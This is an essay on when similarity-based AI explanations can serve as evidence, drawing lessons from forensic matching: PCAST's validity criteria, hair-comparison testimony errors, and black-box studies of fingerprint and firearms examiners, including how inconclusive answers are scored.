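# When similarity-based AI explanations can be trusted as evidence: lessons from forensic science

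## What a match claims, in a crime laboratory and in an AI explanation

A similarity-based explanation supports an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output by showing something that resembles the input or the model's internal state. Forensic examiners have offered courts the same kind of support for more than a century. For example, an examiner testifies that a cartridge case from a crime scene matches a particular gun because its marks look like those on cases test-fired from that gun. Similarly, when an image classifier labels a photograph "cat", explanation software may justify the label by displaying similar cat photographs from the training data. In both cases, someone has to decide how much to believe based on the similarity.

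Similarity-based AI explanations take several forms. Some image models compare each new picture with image patches stored during training. Other methods search the training data for examples that resemble the input or seem to have contributed to the output. Researchers who study the internals of language models often interpret a feature (a pattern of activity that recurs across inputs) by collecting texts that activate it. When a new text activates the feature, they treat that text as another example of whatever the collected texts have in common.

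Forensic science is a useful comparison for similarity-based AI explanations because its matches have already been closely scrutinized. Courts accepted them for decades before anyone had properly measured how often they were wrong. When DNA testing made it possible to check, some methods turned out to be far less reliable than juries had been told.

A match is the claim that two items are similar enough to support a conclusion about a common source, class or cause. An overseer is a person, institution or AI model that checks another AI system and acts on what it finds. A juror has roughly that role towards a forensic examiner. Any test of matching needs ground truth, the correct answer that only the people running the test know. The false positive rate is the share of truly non-matching pairs that the examiner or program declares a match. The false negative rate is the share of truly matching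 pairs that it declares a non-match. An examiner can also answer "inconclusive", which declares neither. The hardest pairs are close non-matches, which look very alike but have different sources or, in the AI case, no causal link.

### The links of a match

Calling something a "match" implies four claims: someone measured the similarity correctly, that much similarity is rare among things that do not match, the similarity comes from the real source or cause, and the reader infers no more than the other three support. Any one of these claims can be false even if the others are true.

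A match can be measured reliably and still be weak evidence if the matching features are common, as the FBI's analysis of bullet lead shows. From the 1960s until 2005, the FBI compared the chemical elements in crime-scene bullets with those in a suspect's unused ammunition to decide whether they came from the same box. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a review by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), reports that a scientific committee examined the practice in 2004 and found the chemical measurements reliable. But a single uniform batch of lead could yield anything from 12,000 to more than 35 million bullets, and an indistinguishable batch might have been produced at another time and place. Even a perfect match was therefore very weak evidence that two bullets came from the same box. The FBI dropped the technique in 2005, though it insisted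 that the scientific foundation was firm.

A computed similarity score is easy to misread in the same way. The software will return the same number every time, to many decimal places, but that precision doesn't show how many unrelated training images would have scored as high.

Even a rare similarity can have the wrong cause. The chance that two people share a full DNA profile is tiny, but PCAST points out that the chance of human error, such as mixing up or contaminating samples, is much higher. If a suspect's DNA contaminates the crime-scene sample in the laboratory, the resulting match is accurate and extremely unlikely to be a coincidence, but it is worthless as evidence. Similarly, suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cats largely by the sofas they sit on. The software could still display a training photograph of a strikingly similar cat, even though the cat's face had little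 to do with the label. That explanation would have high plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces its readers, but low faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output.

A reader may be told something true and conclude something false. For example, it can be accurate to say that two hairs look alike under a microscope, but concluding that a particular man was in the room is a much stronger claim.

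### What the forensic reviews found

Only tests can show how well an examiner can tell apart impressions from different sources. For a long time, examiners had an argument that seemed to make such tests unnecessary. They reasoned that every finger has its own ridge pattern and every gun barrel leaves its own marks, so two sufficiently clear patterns that match must share a source. *After Uniqueness* (2018), an article written for judges and lawyers, explains why this argument fails. Nobody can compare every finger with every other, so nobody can demonstrate the premise. More importantly, the premise would not help much even if it were true, because examiners compare impressions, which can be smudged, partial or distorted. Every human face may be unique, and people still mistake one person for another in a poor photograph.

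Under the replacement logic, an examiner considers how likely the observed similarities and discrepancies would be if the items shared a source, and how likely they would be if the items did not. An examiner who considers only the first probability has not yet assessed the strength of the evidence.

DNA analysis revealed problems with other forensic matching methods, but first it had to be made reliable itself. In the late 1980s, courts heard that DNA evidence, too, was infallible. Laboratories had no validated procedure for deciding when two DNA patterns matched, or for working out how often a match would arise by chance. In a 1989 New York murder case, *People v. Castro*, independent experts for both sides agreed that the DNA evidence was unreliable, and the judge excluded it. Scientists then rebuilt the method. By 2016, according to PCAST, re-examining old cases with DNA had exonerated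 342 people, many of whom had been convicted partly on testimony that hairs, bullets, bitemarks or shoe treads matched.

The National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) was a general review requested by Congress. Its central finding was that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a specific individual or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The committee distinguished identifying an individual from placing a specimen in a class. It thought that hair, for instance, might give reliable evidence about some characteristics of the person it came from but could not identify that person. According to the study's press release, *'Badly Fragmented' Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul* (National Academies, 2009), experts had no consistent meaning for "match" or "consistent with",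 although both phrases strongly influenced juries.

The chapter of the National Academy of Sciences study on individual disciplines gives five reasons why DNA analysis passed its review. Biology explains why the profiles differ between people. Scientists chose the 13 genetic sites then in use so that two people would almost never match on all of them. Researchers had estimated the probability of a false positive, at least roughly and in some settings. Laboratories followed well-specified procedures that outsiders could validate, and they had clear, repeatable standards for interpreting and reporting results. Many other forensic techniques had developed from observation and experience, without experiments to test their reliability. When an AI system explains why it labeled a picture "cat" by showing a similar picture, the similarity alone provides few of these five things.

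PCAST took up the question seven years later and defined the terms that most of the later debate uses. Foundational validity means that a method can, in principle, be reliable. It requires empirical studies showing that the method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Validity as applied means that the examiner carried out the method reliably in the case at hand and reported the result within the method's tested limits. To establish this, the examiner must have demonstrated competence in tests, open the procedures and notes to review, report the method's error rates, and show that the samples in the original studies resemble those in the case.

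How to establish foundational validity depends on the kind of method. An objective method has steps defined so fully that a machine, or a person exercising little judgment, could carry them out, and researchers can check each step separately. A subjective method relies on an examiner's judgment about which features to select and how much agreement is enough. Nobody can inspect those steps, so PCAST wanted researchers to treat the examiner as a black box. In a black-box study, many examiners judge many pairs with known answers, and the researchers count the errors regardless of the examiners' reasoning. PCAST did not accept experience, certification or professional consensus as a substitute. It wrote that a statement that two samples are similar is "scientifically meaningless" without an estimate of accuracy.

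The council then went through seven methods.

| Method | PCAST's verdict on foundational validity (2016) | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person, or a simple mixture of two | Established | Measured accuracy at each step; chance matches estimated from genetic databases |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Not established for examiners' subjective analysis; established for some software within narrow limits | Software tested on three-person mixtures with at least 20% of the DNA from the minor contributor |
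| Bitemarks | Far from established, with poor prospects | High false positive rates; examiners disagree even on whether a mark is a human bite |
| Latent fingerprints | Established, as a subjective method | Black-box studies, which also revealed a substantial false positive rate |
| Firearms | Not yet established | Only one appropriately designed black-box study |
| Footwear, when tied to one particular shoe | Not established | No appropriate black-box studies |
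| Microscopic hair comparison | No full evaluation; the studies offered in support do not establish it | Flaws in a handful of papers from the 1970s and 1980s |

PCAST reached these verdicts for different reasons. Footwear analysis had no adequate test. Firearms analysis had one, but PCAST wanted at least two. Researchers have since run more firearms tests, and they dispute how to count the errors. Bitemark analysis had undergone some testing and had done badly. A method with no measured error rate might turn out to be good, but nobody relying on it can know whether it is.

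The National District Attorneys Association objected, suggesting that methods which rest on experience and make no claim to be science do not need validation studies. According to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), PCAST replied that it is unclear how else anyone would test them. Some defenders propose having a second examiner repeat the comparison blind, but that mostly measures whether examiners agree, and two people with the same training can make the same mistake. PCAST seems to have the stronger argument, because calling a method a craft does not make it any less likely to be wrong about where a bullet came from.

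### Microscopic hair comparison

Hair comparison is the best-documented case of experts claiming more in testimony than their evidence supported. An examiner compares a hair from the crime scene with a hair from a known person under a microscope and reports an inclusion, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. The US Department of Justice concedes in a paper on the method that the science does not support singling out one individual, attaching a statistical weight to the result or claiming a zero error rate.

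Examiners made such statements anyway. Brandon Garrett's *Bad Hair* (2016) describes the trial of Santae Tribble, where an FBI analyst testified that crime-scene hairs matched Tribble's in all microscopic characteristics, and that he had only very rarely seen two people's hairs agree. The prosecutor then told the jury that there was perhaps one chance in 10 million that the hair was someone else's. Tribble served 23 years. DNA tests later showed that the 13 hairs came from a dog and three people other than Tribble.

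Three different FBI hair examiners had helped to convict three men who were later exonerated by DNA. The FBI and the Justice Department then agreed to review old cases, and identified nearly 3,000 that might be affected. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), a joint announcement with the government and the defence lawyers' association, gave the first results. In the trials reviewed so far, examiners' testimony had incriminated the defendant in 268, and examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of those (96%). Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or in written reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of the defendants sentenced to death had already been executed. A 2018 update covered 484 cases and found erroneous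 statements in 93% of them.

The 96% figure measures how often examiners overstated what a hair match showed, not how often the match was false. The reviewers looked for three kinds of overstatement: claiming that the hair could only have come from one person, giving a probability with no data behind it, and citing the number of cases the examiner had worked on as proof of accuracy.

A 2002 study gives better evidence about the matches themselves. FBI scientists used mitochondrial DNA, which passes down the maternal line, to recheck 170 of the laboratory's own hair comparisons. Examiners had found the hairs microscopically indistinguishable in 80 cases, but the DNA showed that the hairs came from different people in 9 of those, or 11%. Nine is probably a minimum, because maternal relatives share the same mitochondrial profile and the test can miss some wrong matches. The 11% is a share of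 declared matches, not of truly non-matching pairs, so it is not a false positive rate as defined above. PCAST notes that the examiners may have done nothing wrong in these nine cases, because the hairs may have shared the features by chance. Earlier research had suggested a false positive rate of around 1 in 40,000.

*Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to doubt that examiners just needed to choose their words better. The researchers found at least 129 people whose false convictions rested at least partly on hair comparison, and studied 125 of the cases. State and local examiners, who testified in most of them, kept within the FBI's standard of appropriate testimony 61% of the time. Phrases such as "similar" and "consistent with" contributed to false convictions at least as often as the egregious claims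 did. A court wrongly convicted Steven Avery of rape in 1985 after the state's analyst called a hair "consistent" with the victim's, even though she conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another and that she could give no probability.

Kirk Odom's case was similar. An FBI specialist testified that a hair on the victim's nightgown was consistent with Odom's, and the victim had also identified him. Tucker (2015) reports in *FBI hair analysis problems reveal limits of forensic science* that DNA testing some 30 years later showed the hair was not his. A match can do harm even when it is not the only evidence, because it can lend support to another mistake.

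Every case that Cole and colleagues studied ended in a false conviction, so their data cannot show how often the same cautious phrases accompanied correct convictions, or what any jury would have decided without the hair evidence. But the cases do show that a technically accurate "consistent with" does not always prevent a false conviction. Cole and colleagues also found that FBI examiners' erroneous statements were 86% more common at trial than in their written reports, and they attribute the difference to the pressure to convict.

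### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Much of this applies directly to AI. An overseer who sees an input beside a similar training example needs to know how often equally similar examples turn up when they had nothing to do with the output. The caption "similar to" doesn't give that rate, just as "consistent with" didn't in forensics. PCAST's division between objective and subjective methods is also useful here. The similarity calculation is an objective step that engineers can inspect. A person's or an AI model's judgment of what the similarity means is closer to a subjective method and needs black-box testing.

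An AI developer who holds the training set can count how many of its images score above any given similarity. Forensic examiners have never been able to make an equivalent count, because nobody has a complete collection of the world's hairs or gun barrels.

The analogy weakens because an AI output has no single source in the way a cartridge case does. The case came from one gun, and that fact was settled before any examiner looked at it. Training, by contrast, adjusts the same internal parameters repeatedly in response to many examples, each of which may contribute a little to any later output. "The model chose this label because of that image" could mean that the label would have changed if developers had left the image out of training. It could also mean that the model now relies on a feature the two images share, so that altering the feature in the input would change the label. Testing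 these two claims takes different experiments, and both claims may be false of a similar-looking image. Testers of AI matches therefore have to decide what counts as a true match before they can count errors. Testers of firearms examiners don't have to, because they fired the guns themselves and know which one each case came from.

A forensic match is the conclusion that the examiner wants the court to accept, whereas an AI match is offered as a reason for some further conclusion. An AI match can therefore faithfully explain an output that is wrong. If a classifier labels a fox "cat" because the fox resembles certain training cats, showing those cats correctly explains the mistake. An overseer who treats the quality of the match as evidence for the label will be misled.

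AI explanations are easier to test than forensic examiners. Examiners cannot learn their error rates from casework, because nobody independently knows the right answer in real cases. Researchers have to create pairs with known sources and recruit examiners to judge them. With an AI system, researchers can plant a known cause. They might add a small mark to some of the cat photographs, train a model until it relies on the mark, and then check whether the explanation method picks out the marked photographs. Once the model is trained, they can easily rerun the test thousands of times, with no examiner getting tired or guessing that it is a test. But training a large model afresh for every planted cause takes a lot of computing, so many such tests will use small models. Planted causes may also be cleaner than the ones models pick up by themselves. PCAST wanted tests run under conditions appropriate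 to the intended use, and finding a planted mark does not show that a method can find a subtle, natural cause.

The results may also become outdated faster for AI matches, because developers replace models frequently. A person's ridge patterns stay the same when a laboratory buys new equipment, but a new version of a model may represent the same images quite differently, so two pictures that were close together in the old version may be far apart in the new one. The nearest forensic precedent is probably the software for complex DNA mixtures. PCAST asked whether the method was valid, whether the program implemented it correctly, and what range of samples it had been tested on, then limited its approval to that range. For an AI match, the description of the range should include the model version, and an error rate measured on an older version needs to be checked again before an overseer applies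 it to a newer one.

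## How forensic science measures the error rate of a match

Examiners' own estimates are a poor guide to how often they are wrong. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey that asked 183 forensic examiners about error rates in various disciplines. For pattern evidence, such as fingerprints, some thought a false positive was impossible and others thought it happened half the time. Of those surveyed, 79% could not name a source for their estimates. A black-box study measures the error rate by counting the errors examiners make, instead of relying on their estimates.

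### Running a black-box study

For a large firearms study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, FBI scientists Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) advertised for volunteers through a professional association, conferences and mailing lists. Of the 256 examiners who expressed interest, 173 took part. The researchers turned away the FBI's own examiners to avoid a conflict of interest.

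To get pairs with known answers, they fired pistols 28,250 times and recorded which gun had produced each bullet and cartridge case. To make the comparisons hard, they chose steel cartridge cases, which take marks less readily than brass. Most of the pistols had barrels and slides made one after another on the production line, which can share marks left by the factory's tools. Each test item had one "questioned" bullet or case and two known ones from a single gun of the same make and model. The examiner had to decide whether that gun had also fired the questioned one. About a third of the items were true matches, but the proportion varied between packets so that examiners could not guess the remaining answers by counting the matches they had already found.

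Many of the questioned items had no match in the packet, a design that researchers call an open set. In a closed set, the right gun is always among the options, so an examiner can succeed by picking the closest one. *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2025) reproduces a table from PCAST's report that compares error rates across study designs. In four closed-set studies, examiners made 2 false matches and 10,205 correct exclusions, or about 1 error in 5,100 definite answers. In a study that used independent pairs, examiners made 22 false matches and 1,421 correct exclusions, or about 1 error in 66. The studies also used different guns and examiners, but these differences were probably too small to explain the gap.

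Monson and colleagues hid the answers by having one group of staff correspond with the examiners while another prepared and scored the specimens. The two groups did not share information about individual specimens. The examiners knew they were taking part in a study. Hiding this too would have required mixing test specimens into ordinary casework, which the researchers considered nearly unworkable on this scale and incompatible with the rules on informed consent.

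Examiners looked at each item through a comparison microscope and reported an identification (a match), an elimination (a non-match) or one of three grades of inconclusive, depending on whether the marks favoured a match, a non-match or neither. They could also call an item unsuitable for examination. The researchers asked them not to consult colleagues or use their laboratories' usual checks, so the results reflect individual examiners working alone.

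The researchers then calculated both error rates, leaving out items that examiners had called unsuitable. Examiners wrongly identified 26 of 2,835 different-source pairs of cartridge cases, a false positive rate of 0.92%, and wrongly eliminated 25 of 1,420 same-source pairs, a false negative rate of 1.76%.

A count of errors only estimates the underlying rate, so researchers add confidence limits, which give the range of rates reasonably compatible with the count. If examiners make no mistakes in 100 different-source comparisons, the true error rate could still be 3%, because a method with that rate would produce no errors in about 1 in 20 such tests. This calculation assumes that every comparison has the same chance of error. Monson and colleagues found strong evidence that examiners differed, so they used a beta-binomial model, which gives each examiner an individual error probability and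 estimates how those probabilities vary. For cartridge cases, they estimated an average false positive rate of 0.93%, with 95% confidence limits of 0.55% and 1.57%.

### The FBI fingerprint study

The best-known black-box study grew out of the FBI's 2004 arrest of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer it had wrongly matched to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. According to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), the FBI then set up a committee to examine the scientific basis of fingerprint comparison, and in 2006 the committee recommended black-box testing. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), from the FBI and the non-profit research organisation Noblis, published the study's results in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*.

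Fingerprint experts selected 744 pairs of prints. Each pair had a latent print, the kind people leave at crime scenes, and a print collected from a known person under controlled conditions. About 70% of the pairs matched. For the rest, the researchers searched a database for similar-looking prints from different people, so the test had more close non-matches than many other studies. The 169 volunteer examiners each judged about 100 pairs, making 17,121 decisions in total.

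The fingerprint examiners declared a false match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, a false positive rate of 0.1%. If all 4,083 comparisons carried the same risk, six errors would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The false negative rate was much higher, at 7.5%. Five examiners made all six false matches, while most examiners wrongly excluded a true match at least once. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* reports the same imbalance in a later test of palm prints, in which 226 examiners had a false positive rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 9.5%.

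Even specialists can misread these figures. The National Institute of Justice article explains the 0.1% as the share of declared matches that were wrong, but a false positive rate is the share of non-matching pairs that were declared matches. The share of declared matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the pairs truly match, which nobody knows in casework.

No two examiners made the same false match, which suggests that a second examiner working independently would have caught all six. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their match decisions and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. The retest included four of the six false matches, and the examiners repeated none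 of them. This is encouraging evidence for independent checking, but it is based on very few errors.

In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, the statisticians Luby and Kadane (2025) find the 0.1% error rate hard to believe, given that people fail about 7% of the image puzzles that websites use to screen out bots, and that estimates of diagnostic error in radiology often fall between 2% and 4%. The comparison is loose, because fingerprint examiners could decline to answer and often did. They reached no definite conclusion in 63% of their decisions on matching pairs and 29% of those on non-matching pairs, including the latent prints they rejected as useless before making any comparison.

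### The firearms studies

The only firearms study that PCAST accepted in 2016 came from the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory. In it, 218 examiners compared cartridge cases from 25 Ruger pistols, making 22 false matches and 1,421 correct exclusions. Counting only these definite answers, PCAST calculated a false positive rate of 1 in 66, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 1 in 46.

The second figure soon influenced a trial, *United States v. Shipp* (2019). The judge cited a possible error rate of 1 in 46 examinations, contrasted it with the far lower rates for DNA, and let the examiner testify only that the marks were "consistent with" the gun. The hair cases showed that this phrase can still mislead a jury.

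Monson and colleagues collected much more data, with 4,320 comparisons of bullets and 4,320 of cartridge cases. They estimated false positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, and false negative rates of 2.87% and 1.87%. They argue that error rates in casework are probably no higher than these, because they chose difficult specimens and did not allow the second opinions that many laboratories require.

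Error rates varied widely between examiners. About 80% of them made no errors on bullets, and a similar share made none on cartridge cases. Thirteen of the 173 examiners made almost half of the errors. One declared a match for 4 of 18 non-matching bullet sets. The average error rate that a court hears may therefore be too high for most examiners and far too low for a few.

### How to count inconclusive answers

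The low false positive rates in these studies depend on how researchers score inconclusive answers. In a hypothetical study, examiners judge 1,000 different-source pairs. They declare 10 false matches, eliminate 490 pairs and call 500 inconclusive. The error rate is 1% (10 in 1,000) if inconclusives count as correct, 2% (10 in 500) if the researchers drop them, and 51% (510 in 1,000) if they count as errors.

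The invented numbers are close to the real ones, as the counts from the firearms studies show.

| Different-source pairs | False matches | Eliminations | Inconclusive | Error rate if inconclusives are correct | If dropped | If errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10 | 490 | 500 | 1% | 2% | 51% |
| Ames Laboratory, cartridge cases (2014) | 22 | 1,421 | 735 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 35% |
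| FBI scientists, cartridge cases (2022) | 26 | 1,375 | 1,434 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51% |
| FBI scientists, bullets (2022) | 20 | 961 | 1,861 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |

For the FBI fingerprint study, Luby and Kadane calculate 0.1%, 0.2% and 21%.

Each of the three methods has a drawback. Counting inconclusives as correct gives a perfect score to an examiner who calls every pair inconclusive. Dropping them bases the score only on definite answers, so examiners can still protect their score by calling the hard pairs inconclusive. Counting them as errors penalises an examiner who rightly declines to draw a conclusion from a badly damaged bullet. The same problems would arise in testing an AI system that could abstain from judging a match.

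Monson and colleagues do not count inconclusives as errors. A bullet can be damaged when it hits a wall, or the barrel can leave too few marks on it, and an examiner who then answers "inconclusive" has made no claim about the source that could be false. They also regard the option as a safeguard, because examiners who had to choose between a match and a non-match would make more false identifications. They think adding inconclusives to false matches would combine two different things into one misleading number.

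Others would leave inconclusives out of the calculation. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that a handwriting study had effectively counted inconclusives as correct by keeping them in the denominator. Examiners in that study had made 114 false matches in 3,713 decisions about samples from different writers, and dropping the inconclusives raised the false positive rate from 3.1% to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they count inconclusives as neither errors nor correct decisions, since inconclusives don't add to the rates of correct answers either. They had also published Kukucka's preferred rate among several others. Dropping inconclusives made little difference there because the handwriting examiners gave relatively few of them. In the firearms study by Monson and colleagues, dropping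 them doubles the rate for cartridge cases and nearly triples it for bullets.

In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, the statisticians Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) recommend a procedure borrowed from medical testing, which calculates the error rates once with every inconclusive treated as an identification and again with every inconclusive treated as an elimination. For Monson and colleagues' cartridge cases, this gives a false positive rate between 0.9% and 51% and a false negative rate between 1.8% and 25.6%. These ranges reflect the uncertainty, but they are too wide to be much use to a court.

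Luby and Kadane try to narrow the range by estimating how much the examiners and the items each contribute to the inconclusives. Suppose a study has eight examiners and four items, and a quarter of the answers are inconclusive. If two examiners answered "inconclusive" to everything and the others never did, the examiners seem responsible. If every examiner answered "inconclusive" only to the same item, that item was probably too poor to judge. Real studies fall in between, so Luby and Kadane calculate how much the inconclusive rate varies between examiners and how much it varies between items. They divide the examiner variance by the sum of the two variances and treat that proportion of the inconclusives as failures by the examiners. They call the result a failure rate, to distinguish it from the rate of false matches.

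In the fingerprint study, the method attributes about 20% of the inconclusives on non-matching pairs to the examiners, which gives a failure rate of 4.2%, compared with the published false positive rate of 0.1%. For bullets, it attributes 87% to the examiners, and the failure rate is 51%. That figure covers only the examiners who sometimes eliminated a gun because of its individual marks. Some laboratories forbid such eliminations, so their examiners have to answer "inconclusive" whenever two guns of the same model leave different marks. For examiners who never made such an elimination, the failure rate is 26% when calculated directly from the answers and 99.5% when calculated from a statistical model that adjusts for which items each examiner saw. Because the estimate depends so much on how it is calculated, it is weak evidence of how often those examiners fail. The method also relies on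 agreement among examiners, so if all of them were equally overcautious, it would attribute their inconclusives to the items.

In *'Inconclusives'*, a commentary on their paper, Biedermann (2026) welcomes the attention to patterns but rejects the idea that an inconclusive can be wrong. The truth is either "same source" or "different source", and an examiner who reports "inconclusive" has asserted neither, so there is nothing to compare with the truth. Nor is inconclusiveness a property of the bullet or fingerprint, which has a source even when it is hard to judge. Biedermann suspects that the failure rate implicitly treats some inconclusives as mistakes. He would drop the three categories and have examiners report how strongly the observed features support one source over another, in line with the likelihood ratio approach. He acknowledges that examiners, especially fingerprint examiners,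 are unlikely to adopt this soon.

Biedermann is right that "I can't tell" is not a false statement. But a false positive rate of 1% is easy to misread as meaning that examiners recognise 99% of non-matches. In the study by Monson and colleagues, examiners eliminated only 48.5% of the non-matching cartridge cases and 33.8% of the non-matching bullets. When a suspect's gun did not fire the bullet, an inconclusive answer denies them evidence that might have cleared them. Luby and Kadane also cite a report that prosecutors may present inconclusive results as evidence of guilt. The cartridge-case data suggest the opposite, since examiners answered "inconclusive" for 51% of the non-matching pairs and only 24% of the matching ones. A single percentage cannot convey all this, so a study should publish the number of identifications, eliminations and inconclusives separately for matching and non-matching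 pairs.

### Volunteers, missing answers and too few guns

Cuellar and colleagues found problems beyond inconclusives when they reviewed 28 black-box studies of firearms examination against the standards for validating medical tests. They concluded that every study had flaws serious enough to make it invalid as evidence for the method. None of the research teams calculated in advance how many examiners and guns they needed, or showed that their examiners, guns and ammunition were representative of casework. All of the studies had invalid confidence intervals or none, and almost all handled missing answers badly.

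Volunteers may be more careful or more confident than examiners who don't volunteer. Monson and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that volunteers perform better, and they found no significant difference in accuracy between participants who withdrew early and those who continued. But there were so few errors that the test could easily have missed a real difference. It also could not include the 83 examiners who expressed interest but did not take part.

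Missing answers can bias a study in the same direction. If examiners skip the pairs they find hardest, or the weakest examiners drop out, the remaining answers will make examiners seem more accurate than they are. Cuellar and colleagues report that more than 30% of the data were missing in the study by Monson and colleagues. Statistical methods can reduce this bias by using what researchers know about the people who did not respond, but none of the 28 studies applied them.

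It is harder to tell whether the test pairs were too easy. Monson and colleagues deliberately made theirs difficult in several ways, but none of the 28 studies reported using damaged or corroded guns, which turn up in casework. A test can be harder than casework in one respect and easier in another, and a single error rate does not show which effect is larger.

The number of guns matters because some leave marks that are much easier to judge than others. When Monson and colleagues tested 27 Beretta pistols of the same model, examiners correctly eliminated between 26% and 86% of the non-matching cartridge cases, depending on the pistol. Thousands of comparisons from a few dozen guns therefore provide less information than the same number from many more guns. The published confidence interval for the cartridge-case test, which used 37 guns, had an upper limit of 1.57%. Cuellar and colleagues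 calculate that allowing for differences between guns would raise that limit to at least 18%.

The 18% figure is a cautious limit, not an estimate of how often examiners make false matches. The calculation uses the number of guns, the estimated error rate and the design of the study, but not how much false matches varied from gun to gun. It shows that the study had too few guns to support its narrow interval. Cuellar and colleagues conclude that the error rates of firearms examiners remain unknown. Alicia Carriquiry, a statistician who has criticised the same studies, told the science magazine Undark that firearms examination is not junk science. She said that good microscopes and appropriate statistical methods give good results, and that the weakness is examiners' subjective evaluation of the marks.

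Many studies also fail to report how often examiners miss a true match. Cuellar found that only 45% of the 28 studies gave both the false positive and false negative rates. A false positive rate means little alone, because an examiner could achieve 0% by eliminating every pair. Courts have tended to focus on false positives because a false match can convict an innocent person, but a false elimination can too. Suppose the police believe that one of three guns fired the fatal bullet. If an examiner wrongly eliminates the gun that fired it and correctly eliminates another, suspicion falls on the owner of the third, even though no examiner has matched that gun to the bullet.

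### The Houston blind tests

Another weakness of all these studies is that the examiners knew they were being tested. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* reports that Peter Stout, head of the Houston Forensic Science Center, tried to avoid this by slipping mock cases into the firearms examiners' ordinary work, starting in 2015. Examiners knew that this could happen. Anyone who spotted a mock case won a gift card, and anyone who mistook a real case for a test owed Stout a dollar. One examiner recognised a mock case because the gun smelled too old for the supposed crime.

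In 2025 the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, working with Stout and others, compared the tests that examiners had spotted with those they had not. Three of the 11 examiners had recognised mock cases, and examiners who realised they were handling a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". Scurich sees this as direct proof that examiners behave differently when they know they are being tested. If so, the published studies may understate false matches in casework, because examiners under test answer "inconclusive" on some hard pairs they would otherwise get wrong.

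Earlier evidence also suggested that examiners reach inconclusive results more often in studies than in casework. In a 2022 survey by Scurich and colleagues, firearms examiners reported that about 20% of their casework was inconclusive, whereas the rate in some studies exceeds 50%. But researchers often choose hard pairs on purpose, which would raise the rate even if examiners behaved as usual. Luby and Kadane note that one could also expect fewer inconclusive results in studies, because examiners might take more risks when a mistake can't send anyone to prison.

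The Houston data cannot settle whether examiners reach more inconclusives because they recognise a test. The data cover only three examiners in one laboratory, and Stout himself doubts that the results generalise to the roughly 900 firearms examiners he estimates work in the United States. The recognised tests were also not a random selection. Specimens that look artificial may be unusually hard to judge, and that difficulty could explain the extra inconclusives.

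Max Guyll, a psychologist who has run his own firearms study, told Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions from the data. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said that the paper had quoted his testimony without important context, and that one laboratory's quality checks are not comparable with national studies. The editor of the journal that published the paper said that the journal had opened an investigation in response to concerns. By contrast, the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror wrote that the Houston data refute the whole approach of black-box studies as conducted so far. Three examiners are too few to support that conclusion, but the result is a good reason to run larger blind tests.

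### Are black-box studies necessary?

The Department of Justice, including the FBI, has objected to PCAST's insistence on black-box studies since the day the report came out. The department first complained, in September 2016, that PCAST had overlooked numerous suitable studies, but that December it told PCAST that it had no additional studies to offer. PCAST responded to the objections in an addendum (PCAST, 2017). It had asked for further evidence, and 26 parties replied. It considered the more than 400 papers they cited, most of which it had already reviewed, and none changed its verdict on any method.

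Many forensic organisations again cited experience and training, which PCAST had rejected as substitutes for testing. They also pointed to research on how features vary between sources. PCAST answered that this research is a valuable starting point but cannot show how often examiners get the right answer.

A committee of fingerprint specialists worried that requiring black-box studies to establish validity might take money away from research into how examiners reach their decisions. That research could eventually turn a subjective method into an objective one. PCAST partly agreed. It thought fingerprint analysis, which already had good black-box studies, would now benefit more from work on objective methods. A discipline without such studies could stop offering subjective testimony and develop an objective method instead.

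The Department of Justice set out a fuller case in a statement that came after PCAST's addendum, so the addendum does not answer it. The department accepts each of PCAST's criteria for a good study, such as hidden answers, representative samples and organisers with no stake in the result, but denies that a study must meet all of them. It points out that the international standard for testing laboratories lets each laboratory choose how to validate its methods. The laboratory still needs evidence that the method works, however. One body the department cites, Australia's National Association of Testing Authorities, accepts a subjective method if the examiner repeatedly gets correct results on known positives and negatives, which is very close to a black-box test.

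The department also argues that studies with different limitations can support one another, so the literature as a whole may justify a conclusion that no single study could. This is reasonable when the limitations differ, but Cuellar and colleagues reply, in effect, that the firearms studies mostly share the same flaws, so combining them does not help.

The department has a stronger argument when it says that an error rate from a study does not automatically apply to a particular examiner in a particular case. Examiners and specimens differ, and laboratories often have a second examiner check the result. But this makes the reliability of an individual match more uncertain without giving a court a better figure to use. Biedermann shares much of the department's scepticism about average error rates but still thinks that courts need them. Even imperfect rates help a court compare techniques,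 and they give it a starting point to adjust for the examiner's record and the quality of the specimen.

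## Prototype networks: matching parts of an image to stored examples

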